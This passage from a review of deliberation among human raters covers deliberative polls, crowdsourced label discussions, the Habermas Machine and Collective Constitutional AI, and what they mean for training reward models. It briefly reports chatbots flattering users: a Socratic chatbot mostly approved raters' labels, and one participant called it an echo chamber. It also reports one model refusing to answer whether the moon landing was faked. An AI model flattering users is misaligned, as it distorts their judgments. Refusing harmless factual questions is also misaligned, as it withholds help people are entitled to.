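"Spread" here means the standard deviation. The increase in spread after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group just missed significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence that the conversations caused the increase is suggestive. The fall in spread in the polls may be partly due to asking people twice, because the Meta forums' control groups converged without any discussion. The party figures are more persuasive, since the gap between parties narrowed somewhat in the polls and didn't narrow at all after the conversations.

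Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models may tell users what they want to hear, while people in a mixed group are less likely to do so. The polls offered an entire event with balanced materials, experts and other people, while the chats lasted ten minutes, so comparing them can't show that the group made the difference. The six models had similar effects, but with about 43 people per model on each topic, the study could have detected only large differences.

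The finding is a reason for rating projects not to replace a discussion group with a cheaper chatbot. The chatbot might move the average label in roughly the same direction but still leave raters further apart. Replacing the people as well appears to work worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, using model agents built from real participants' survey records. The agents failed to match both the panel's starting opinions and its later changes.

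### Reflecting before the discussion

A model could also prepare people to talk to one another. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral introduction to a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and gave an opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some answered a chatbot's questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy in an anonymous text chat.

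| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change before discussion | Average change during discussion | Average change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.30 | not given | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The total change was nearly the same in all three conditions, but some of it happened earlier with the chatbot. The changes at each stage add up to more than the total because some people moved one way and then back. This fits an older finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than while talking. It seems to conflict with Fishkin's experience that information alone does little. Questions that make people examine their own reasons may have an effect that a briefing alone doesn't.

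All the participants later joined a discussion, so the experiment can't show that reflection could replace it. In the video group, one person in six gave a different answer after watching an irrelevant video for seven minutes, which shows how unstable ratings are.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions on qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. About 62 percent of the groups prepared by the chatbot scored above the median control group. The improvement came from groups whose members had disagreed at the start, while one-sided groups showed no measurable improvement. The same language model, Gemma 4, was both the chatbot participants reflected with and the main judge, so its scores might have been biased toward arguments in a style that participants had picked up from it. The team also checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

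The gap between the opinions of a group's most extreme members also shrank most after the chatbot, by 0.56 points compared with 0.37 in the video condition. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions before the discussion. A developer who wants raters to think before they talk should therefore be careful about only asking them to write down their reasons. The developer should also collect the independent label before any reflection begins, because a label collected afterward is no longer a clean record of the view the rater started with.

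### Should a model follow considered views?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that a deliberative poll reveals a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. Most chatbot users, for example, have never spent a weekend discussing how a chatbot should behave. Revel and Pénigaud say the public should be able to recognize itself in a picture of public opinion, and that the opinions in it should come from people who have weighed their own aspirations against competing values. These aims can conflict, because the more discussion changes participants' minds, the less their opinions will resemble those of people who didn't take part.

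The case for considered views is strongest when the answer doesn't show the relevant facts. For example, a reply that draws on past conversations without telling the user may seem more helpful than a generic one, so raters will probably choose it. Americans in the Meta forum favored this practice until they discussed it. Many changed their minds after hearing the arguments, and users who later learn how the system works may do the same.

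The case is weakest for matters such as humor or length. A user who likes short answers isn't missing any information, and it would be odd to give that person long ones because a panel had come to appreciate them.

Contested political questions are harder because, although public opinion after discussion may be better informed, a chatbot that speaks from it would be telling millions of people what they would supposedly think under other conditions. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents a bolder idea behind DeliberationBench, that a model should influence a user's opinions much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. Hewitt and colleagues are more cautious in their paper and advise against training models to hit this target, since a model might produce the same shift in opinion by quite different means, and a model that moved people in another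 direction could occasionally be better informed.

Considered views can also change over time, and the follow-up result doesn't show why the Dallas participants went back to their old opinions. They may have forgotten the arguments, in which case the answers they gave right after deliberating may still be the wiser ones. Or the initial shift may have come mostly from spending a friendly weekend with strangers, in which case the follow-up answers better reflect their considered views. Hewitt and colleagues warn that opinions about AI may become outdated especially quickly because both the technology and people's experience of it keep changing.

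A deliberative poll measures the same people's opinions before and after discussion, so it shows where the choice between the two matters. Both before and after the discussions, large majorities in all four countries wanted users to know about the use of their past conversations and to be able to delete them. A developer can adopt that rule without deciding which kind of opinion should count. In Spain and the United States, however, opinion on using those conversations without telling users reversed after discussion. A developer who follows the later opinion should be ready to explain the rule to users who would have given the earlier one.

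## Experiments in which raters discuss their labels

After settling a general rule, perhaps with the help of a deliberative poll, a developer still needs labels for thousands of individual answers, so any discussion of each answer has to be short. Researchers on crowdsourcing, which splits a large job into small paid online tasks, have tested short discussions since about 2016. *Working in Pairs* (2018) describes this work as relaxing the field's usual assumption that raters work independently. Most of the raters sorted sentences instead of comparing chatbot answers, but some of the sentences had a known correct label, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly, which jury researchers seldom can.

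### Sarcasm, facts and a chat room

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them two kinds of yes-or-no question. The first was whether a product review was sarcastic, and it used 40 short reviews that had split an earlier set of raters three to two. The second was whether a sentence expressed that a particular person had lived or died in a particular place. Official guidelines supplied the correct answer for 25 of the 40 sentences, but they are harder to apply than they sound. For example, the guidelines allow a rater to conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

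Raters first labeled ten texts alone. Software then put people who disagreed about a text into groups of three, always two against one. An hour later they met in a text chat under pseudonyms, and everyone had to write at least one comment explaining their label. In a second session an hour after that, each person added another comment and then chose a final label or marked the text "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' final choices until everyone had answered.

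Two smaller groups of raters did the same work without discussion. One group of 24 only reread the texts, and another of 26 also saw how others had voted. Labels became significantly more accurate only after discussion, so neither rereading nor learning that others disagreed seems to explain the gain. This is some of the best evidence that exchanging reasons helps when there is a correct answer, though the control groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit without discussion.

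The accuracy scores also left out every label that a rater had changed to "irresolvable". If raters who started out wrong chose that option more often, accuracy would rise without anyone finding the right answer.

The gain looks small in the full data. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) recalculated accuracy from the published labels for 21 of the sentences and found that it rose from 47.2 to 48.9 percent after discussion. This understates the effect of discussion because it includes some labels that raters already agreed on and never discussed, but it is close to the gain a developer would get by paying for the whole process. Both percentages are below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin, so adding voters would probably not have helped either.

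### Which disagreements the groups resolved

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved if every member of the group ended on the same yes-or-no label. Groups resolved disagreements less often when members attributed them to subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group blamed subjectivity, the estimated odds of resolution were about one-ninth of those for a similar group in which nobody did. The corresponding ratio for vague definitions was about one-quarter.

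This fits the idea that people can correct one another's errors but not one another's values. However, the raters gave these reasons after the discussion, and some may have called a text subjective because they had just failed to agree about it. The team also asked raters before the discussion why others might disagree, and analyzing those answers would avoid this problem. Once the analysis accounted for the reasons given after the discussion, disagreements about sarcasm were not significantly harder to resolve than those about the factual questions, so the type of task may be a poor guide to which disagreements discussion will resolve.

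Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps in the more successful groups, one person knew the rule and did most of the explaining. Hard texts may also have drawn long arguments from both sides, in which case equal participation resulted from the difficulty and didn't cause the errors. Either way, a moderator who divides speaking time evenly may make a discussion fairer without making it more accurate.

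### Did the groups avoid groupthink?

Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their format discouraged groupthink, the tendency of group members to suppress their doubts and follow the majority. They based this on 136 groups that began split two to one, where they found no significant difference between how often the group settled on the original majority's label and how often it did not (χ² = 0.60, p = 0.44).

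That statistic implies that the majority prevailed in either 63 or 73 of the groups, which is 46 or 54 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent. This range may be wider because many of the groups discussed the same few texts. Failing to find a difference from 50 percent doesn't establish that there is none.

The bigger problem is that "anything else" includes groups that never agreed. Suppose the majority won in 63 groups, the dissenter won in 3, and 70 stayed divided. These results would pass the same test, even though the majority won 21 times as often as the dissenter among groups that agreed. A better test would measure how often the dissenter persuaded the others and how often the dissenter was right.

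The pay scheme may also have encouraged people to give in. The team offered a 50-cent bonus for each text on which the whole group chose the experts' answer, so one holdout could cost everyone the bonus. Still, the majority prevailed only about half the time, far below the 90 percent that Kalven and Zeisel found in juries. Much of that gap probably exists because people were allowed to leave disagreements unresolved, which courts try hard to avoid.

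### Reading an argument or having one

In 2016, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues introduced a simpler format in *MicroTalk*. A rater labels a text, reads another rater's written argument for the opposite label, and decides whether to change their own label. The two raters never talk to each other.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared the MicroTalk procedure, in which raters read a counter-argument, with live argument. Twelve raters used a version of MicroTalk rebuilt on Cicero's own platform. Another 38 chatted in pairs with people who had chosen a different answer, changing partners after each conversation. Each rater answered some or all of 23 hard questions about whether a sentence shows that a person lived somewhere. Average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after live argument and by 6.8 after reading a counter-argument.

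| Format | Change in individual accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a counter-argument (Chen and colleagues' version) | +6.8 points | 14 seconds per text |
| Live argument in pairs (Chen and colleagues) | +16.7 points | 225 seconds per discussion |
| Group chat (Schaekermann and colleagues' labels, recalculated by Khadar and colleagues) | +1.7 points | Two 15-minute sessions for up to ten texts |
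| Questions from a chatbot (Khadar and colleagues) | +11.3 points | About 8 minutes per text, including labeling |

The sentences in all four rows come largely from the same collection, but the raters and the exact sentences differ, so only the top two rows make a reasonably fair comparison. Even those two differ in more than format, since the raters who argued live worked on seven or eight questions at a time instead of 23 and earned ten times as much for each exchange.

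Preparation may explain why Cicero's pairs gained so much more than Schaekermann's groups. Chen and colleagues admitted only people who got every screening question right, taught them to recognize a good argument, and rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names. Raters cited a rule by name in 70 percent of discussions. From the transcripts, the team attributed 79 percent of changed answers to a persuasive argument and 18 percent to learning the rules. Raters who share a written rule can check an argument against it, but people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may have no such rule.

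A second task, based on the word game Codenames, required raters to choose, from seven to ten possible answers, the word related to one set of clues but not to another. Twelve raters improved from 66.7 to 98.8 percent accuracy, but they averaged more than six discussions each on only seven questions. Correct answers had many chances to spread, so the final labels are much closer to one shared answer than to twelve independent ones. One rater, for example, told a partner about having switched to "bridge" because someone in an earlier conversation had explained it.

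Chen and colleagues also tested whether discussion made people better raters. On new sentences that they labeled alone, people who had argued scored 73.9 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for those who had read counter-arguments and 66.7 percent for those who had done neither. The differences weren't statistically significant. If discussion had a lasting effect, a developer could hold a few discussions during rater training and then collect independent labels.

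### A chatbot that asks questions

Khadar and colleagues replaced the other people with a chatbot built on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They instructed it to ask Socratic questions and not to supply outside facts. Each of 133 Americans labeled one review and one sentence from Schaekermann's collection, explained their reasoning to the chatbot, and could then change their labels.

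On the factual task, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 64.8 percent after discussion. Only 71 labels had a known answer, so this was a net gain of eight correct labels. Khadar and colleagues compare the 64.8 percent with the 48.9 percent that people reached in 2018. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two formats. The two groups came from different recruitment platforms seven years apart, and the later group was already more accurate before discussion.

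The two studies also used different mixes of sentences. "Not expressed" was the correct answer for 63 percent of the labels in the chatbot study and 74 percent in the 2018 study. Raters in both studies tended to answer "expressed" too readily, which made the 2018 mix harder. If the 2018 raters had labeled the chatbot study's mix with the same accuracy on each kind of sentence, they would have scored about 55 percent, reducing the gap from 16 points to about 9.

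In the chatbot study, a rater who always answered "not expressed" would have scored 63 percent, almost as well as people did after their conversations. The chatbot sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation outright. That advice could steer them toward "not expressed", which would raise accuracy on this collection despite the faulty reasoning. Accuracy did rise from 44 to 64 percent on sentences that didn't express the relation, but it fell slightly, from 69 to 65 percent, on sentences that did. A fairer test would use equal numbers of both kinds of sentence.

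The share of labels that raters were "very sure" about also rose from 58 to 85 percent across both tasks, whereas it hardly changed in the 2018 data. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the rater's label, and one participant complained of "an echo chamber". If a developer gave more weight to confident labels after such a conversation, the weights would partly reflect how agreeable the chatbot was.

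On sarcasm, raters changed 6 percent of their labels after using the chatbot, compared with 11 percent in the 2018 experiment, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Sarcasm has no answer key, so this comparison shows only how often raters changed their minds, not whether their labels became more accurate.

### When agreement rises

Many labeling projects on subjective topics report that discussion improved agreement. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) had six raters, four of them neurodivergent, label social media posts for hostility toward autistic people. After each round, the group discussed the sentences they disagreed on most, and the researchers revised the labels in response. Agreement began at about −0.3, which is worse than chance, rose to about 0.2 in the second round and ended at a moderate level.

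The study can't cleanly separate the effect of discussion from that of revising the labels, because both changed together and each round used new sentences. The results suggest that the labels were an important cause. Agreement rose from −0.3 to 0.2 when the researchers added a category for posts that had nothing to do with autism. It improved little after another round of discussion, when they also complicated the scheme by separating hostility to autistic people from hostility to disabled people in general. Agreement rose again when they dropped most of the distinctions. Discussion may have helped throughout, with the more complicated scheme hiding the benefit.

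The last stage is more informative because the same raters, after the same discussions, tried several labeling methods. A simple scale gave the highest agreement. Asking which of two sentences was more hostile gave the lowest and took twice as long. The method alone can therefore change agreement substantially. The low agreement on comparisons is a concern for reward modeling, which relies on them, though comparing two answers to one prompt may be easier than comparing two unrelated posts. The study could have isolated the effect of discussion by giving the final labels to new raters who had never talked to one another.

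The discussions changed some opinions. Raters first called a sentence about autistic children's "atypical response" to fear implicitly hostile, then called it explicitly hostile after discussing the belief that there is one normal kind of brain. In group sessions, they were also less confident about labeling a sentence as not hostile and tended to label it "unrelated" instead. The first change may reflect learning and the second looks more like caution around other people, but both could raise agreement.

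*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain on a larger scale. Small groups of raters met weekly for ten weeks while labeling 11,973 news comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. Krippendorff's α averaged 0.52, compared with 0.27 in an ordinary crowdsourcing project, on the five qualities that both projects covered.

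These raters differed greatly from an ordinary crowd. The team interviewed candidates individually, gave them three training sessions and paid them by the hour. All seven who answered a demographic survey lived around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Six were liberals, and the seventh didn't state a political view. Part of the higher agreement may be due to the raters' similarity. If so, the project tested panel composition as much as discussion, and its results are a poor guide to how a politically mixed panel would label moral outrage.

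### Separating unclear items from divided raters

A rater who is unsure what a text means needs different help from two raters who are sure and disagree. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, devised a way to tell these cases apart by asking each rater to mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point. They define ambiguity as the average width of the ranges. Disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap, after allowing for the overlap that chance would produce:

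agreement of rater 1 with rater 2 = (share of rater 1's range that lies inside rater 2's) − (width of rater 2's range)

Disagreement is the negative of this quantity, averaged over raters. With more than two raters, each person's agreement is a sum over the others. Suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.7 to 0.8. Ambiguity is only 0.1, but the ranges don't overlap, so disagreement is +0.1. If both instead mark 0.1 to 0.9, they are very uncertain about the score but their ranges match, so ambiguity is 0.8 and disagreement is −0.2.

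Chen and Zhang tried two remedies on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic a Wikipedia comment is. The first remedy was to provide context, such as the comment someone was replying to. For the second, small groups discussed items that had divided them and wrote a guideline for future raters. The researchers added 11 of these guidelines to the instructions, and new raters then labeled the items alone.

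| Remedy | Measured on | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement on the most disputed tenth | −22.2% | −11.2% |

Each task had 50 items, so a tenth is only five. Items chosen for an extreme score also tend to score less extremely when measured again, even if nothing has changed. However, new raters also labeled the disputed items afresh for the context remedy, and disagreement didn't fall significantly. Remeasurement alone is therefore less likely to explain the result.

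Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some rules were narrow, such as one that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic. Others left as much room for argument as before, such as one that condescending statements are likely to be toxic. On the most disputed word pairs, the new rules made individual raters less sure, perhaps by drawing their attention to meanings they hadn't considered.

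Raters in this format never hear one another's views of an item, so their labels are independent in that sense. But they all follow a rule that two or three people wrote, so an error in that rule could affect every label. If the rule settles a question of values, it also keeps the disagreement out of the reward model's training data, so the format suits developers applying a policy better than those measuring opinion.

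### Estimates with a true answer

Researchers can measure individual and group accuracy exactly in experiments on numerical estimates. Two well-known experiments of this kind seem to reach opposite conclusions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in groups of 12 about facts such as Switzerland's population density. Each person answered five times, and some saw the group's average or everyone's individual estimates between rounds, but nobody exchanged reasons. The estimates moved closer together without the group's average becoming reliably more accurate, and people became more confident.

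*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had a minute to discuss a question and agree on a number. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

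Two differences probably matter. Averaging the Buenos Aires estimates over separate groups preserved some of the independence lost within each group. People there could also explain how they had reached a number, so a group could drop a bad method or adopt a good one. Lorenz's students saw only numbers, so they could copy others but not judge who was right. The theory of correlated errors predicts that such copying will do little to improve the average.

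A piece of arithmetic also shows why studies of raters can make discussion look better than it is:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their answers

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 110 and 150. Their average is 110, which is off by 10, while the typical (root-mean-square) individual error is 34. After seeing one another's guesses, they answer 100, 110 and 120. The typical individual error drops to 13, but the average is still off by 10. The answers have moved closer together, but a developer who averages them gains nothing from the change.

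Schaekermann's study and the main comparison in *Cicero* measured individual accuracy, so part of the improvement could be of this kind. *Cicero* also tested this with a simulation. It kept adding raters to the format in which people read counter-arguments, and combined their answers with an algorithm that gives more weight to raters who seem reliable. Accuracy leveled off below what live argument achieved with the same algorithm. The paper also cites earlier work on similar questions, in which the accuracy of votes among raters who never saw an argument leveled off at 65 percent. On questions this hard, live argument seems to have led raters to correct answers that extra votes would not have produced.

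### Time, money and dropout

Schaekermann's raters spent about an hour working on a set of ten texts, but the work was split into four sessions that started an hour apart, so it took up most of an afternoon. Only 78 percent of raters finished. The team had to exclude 110 of its 418 groups because too few members remained or the lone dissenter had left. Another 102 groups continued with two members, so fewer than half of the groups completed the discussion as designed. Raters who hold minority views are especially hard to replace in this format, since a group without its dissenter has no disagreement to discuss.

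In *Cicero*, one discussion took 225 seconds of raters' time on average, about 17 times as long as reading and answering a counter-argument. The two participants each earned 50 cents, and a plain label cost 5 cents, so one discussion cost as much as 20 independent labels. Chen and colleagues concede that many noisy labels may be better value for ordinary training data. They would reserve argument for difficult test questions and high-stakes decisions.

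The total time is still much lower than for a jury. One Cicero-style discussion for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take about 2,100 hours. Discussing only the 27 percent of cases on which two raters typically disagreed would take about 560 hours. Chatbot answers are longer than single sentences, so the actual times would be higher.

To save money this way, a developer has to know which items raters will disagree on. Raters are poor at predicting this themselves. Schaekermann's raters predicted disagreement with 61 percent accuracy on the factual task, where guessing would score 50 percent, and did no better than chance on the sarcasm task. Collecting two independent labels first is more reliable, and it also records what raters thought before they talked.

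With guidelines, discussion is a one-time expense, because a written rule can be applied to more items at no extra cost. Chen and Zhang paid 40 people $20 each for an hour of discussion, or about $73 for each of their 11 new rules, before bonuses.

### The missing training experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same reward model twice, once on raters' labels from before a discussion and once on their labels from after it. Evidence on whether discussion improves a reward model is therefore indirect. The experiments above show how discussion changes labels, and studies of training show what happens when labels change for other reasons.

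*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is the closest of these studies, although its participants did not discuss their labels. It taught people to judge segments of behavior either by how much reward a segment collected or by how far it fell short of the best possible behavior, and then learned reward functions from their choices. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the standard they had been taught. But only the second led to reward functions that produced near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from the choices of people taught neither standard. Reward functions from the first kind of training did comparatively badly. More consistent labels don't guarantee a better reward function, and the same could be true of labels that raters have discussed.

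*Diverging Preferences* varied how labels were used in training, but not whether raters had discussed them. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues mention training classifiers on their discussed labels, but they report comparing these with ordinary crowd labels only on agreement. The published data from Schaekermann's experiment include private labels from before and after discussion, so they could be used to compare models trained on each set. With 80 short texts, they could support only a small pilot.

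A proper test could have the same raters label several thousand preference pairs privately, discuss them in small groups, and then label them privately again. Comparing a reward model trained on the first labels with one trained on the second would show the total change. A third model, trained on the majority vote from the first labels, would show how much of that change voting alone could have produced. Some raters should also label the pairs twice without discussion, because people change some answers the second time anyway.

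The result could depend on the choice of test pairs. If discussion only enlarged the existing majority for a response, as with polarization in juries, it would widen the score gap without changing the ranking. With enough data, the two models would therefore rank a pair differently only where discussion had reversed the majority. The experiment would need many pairs that most people initially get wrong. It would also need contested pairs, which new raters could label alone to show whether the second model had moved away from the public's present views.

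## Models trained on public input and group agreement

The raters in those experiments each gave a separate label, even after a discussion. A group can also shape a model through something it produces as a whole, such as a statement its members accept or a list of rules for a chatbot. Since 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried several versions of this with members of the public. In most of them, people wrote or voted alone, and a formula, a language model or the researchers combined their contributions.

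### Statements that a whole group can accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse. More than 3,000 people in the UK took part in small groups, and each member wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements based on all of the group's opinions. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The system then ranked the drafts using a welfare function, a formula from economics that combines individual scores into one score for the group.

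This reward model takes as input both a statement and the opinion of the person whose approval it predicts, so it can score the same statement high for one participant and low for another. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would instead learn a blend of their preferences. To train the reward model, the team had each participant rate six statements on a seven-point scale and turned the ratings into preference pairs.

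The welfare function has one adjustable number, α, which sets how heavily it penalizes inequality. With u for a member's predicted approval:

group score = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

At α = 0, this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), and as α grows very large, it approaches the lowest score in the group. The approval scores below are invented.

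| Draft | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower all speed limits | 7 | 7 | 1 | **5.0** | 3.7 | 1 |
| Lower limits in towns only | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | **4.5** | 3 |
| Enforce the present limits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

Choosing by average rating selects the draft that two members love and the third strongly dislikes, while choosing by the least satisfied member's rating selects one that all three find acceptable but none likes much.

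Like max-min training, the worst-off rule depends on comparing one person's score with another's. Bakker and colleagues assume this is possible. If member 3's scores were all 3 points higher, lowering all limits would still have the highest average, but the worst-off rule would switch to selecting lower limits in towns.

Bakker and colleagues compared several welfare functions and found that the choice did not measurably change the average or lowest rating in a group. Perhaps the 16 drafts, all written by one model trained to find consensus, were too similar for the functions to rank them differently.

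More than 70 percent of the time, participants preferred the winning statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions or examples. They also preferred the best statement to the best opinion from another member 65 percent of the time, though nobody had written those opinions as compromises. Ranking statements by predicted approval explains only part of these preferences. It raised agreement by 0.12 on the scale of the team's statistical model, while fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements on examples people had rated as high quality raised agreement by 0.40.

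The statements depended on who was in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than the others, but rated its quality about the same.

Agreement on a group statement can hide disagreement within the group. In one published example, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. Its statement included some of the third person's reasons but left out the call for lower limits.

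### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Members rank the first statements, privately criticize the winner, and then, in an added second round, rank a new set that the model has written in response. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

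The team also replaced the welfare function with a ranked-choice vote. The machine first simulates the vote from predicted rankings, and then the members vote themselves. Using rankings avoids having to compare different people's scores. The voting rule is also independent of clones, so near-copies of a statement don't split its support. A Borda count lacks this protection, which is why adding a slightly worse copy of response A could reverse the order of A and B in the earlier example.

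The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offering a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they got no round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

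Groups became less divided, with agreement rising by about 8 points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority's side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change, so repeated questioning or exposure to other views probably didn't cause the convergence. Human mediators seemed to produce a similar effect when their statements won, so the effect may come from mediation itself rather than anything specific to the machine.

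The researchers estimated how much weight minorities received by placing opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29 percent of divided groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. If the majority's average position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the increase moves the statement from +0.42 to +0.28. The measure is rough, because positions on this line explained only 41 percent of the variation in people's own ratings.

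People's opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of initially divided discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. A model trained on the final statements would therefore learn a somewhat different view from one trained on members' final ratings.

A machine that writes statements for every group could also push all the groups' opinions in the same direction. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, opinion shifted the same way across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which opinions shifted (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive, so a modest influence remains possible.

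Critics have questioned both the aim of this work and the evidence for it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people who message a machine privately lose body language and the chance to build relationships. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few studies have tested whether language models help with such tasks. The assembly's results are also a weaker guide to considered views than those of a deliberative poll, because the machine doesn't check facts and the assembly had no expert testimony.

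### A constitution by vote

The Habermas Machine serves whichever group is using it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, instead tried to build the public's views into a general chatbot. They started from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does part of the raters' work. The model reads two responses and a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", from a written list called the constitution. It picks the response that better fits the principle, and its choices serve as preference labels.

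In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults for the principles. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't supply data on race, and the team excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website for collecting opinions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss anything, so the result measures their views at the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people deliberate might produce "a more reflective public voice".

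The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training can't meet, which left 275. Software divided the voters into two clusters by how they had voted. The score for each statement was its group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share agreeing in cluster 1) × (share agreeing in cluster 2)

Suppose 95 percent of the larger cluster and 60 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.57, although more than 80 percent of all voters support it. A statement with 86 percent support in both clusters scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. Like the geometric mean in the speed-limit example, multiplication lowers the score when either cluster's support is low, and it gives both clusters equal weight, whatever their size.

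*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly addresses this objection. It protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form a cluster, but 50 people with an unusual shared concern would be absorbed into one of the two clusters. The formula also selects for consensus, so the constitution gives little guidance on the questions that divide people most.

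### What the public's constitution changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, with everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. (Sana and colleagues later built their test questions from these public principles.)

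| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Reliance on social stereotypes (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

An Elo rating is a score from head-to-head comparisons, and a model rated 22 points higher is expected to win about 53 percent of them. Huang and colleagues call the fourth measure "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it is unclear which model did better on it, but the difference is small either way.

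The fall in stereotyping is the clearest benefit. The models differed only in their constitutions, so the wording of the principles must have caused it, unless it was due to chance in a single training run. It is unclear whether it mattered that the public wrote the principles, since a developer could have added the same emphasis on impartiality without consulting anyone.

On a test of political opinions, the model with the public's constitution matched Americans' survey answers less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model resembled the public less because it behaved as the public had voted for it to behave. A developer who wants a model to match people's present views has to decide whether to match their views on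 politics or their views on how a chatbot should handle politics.

*C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet examined how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Some examples were encouraging, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

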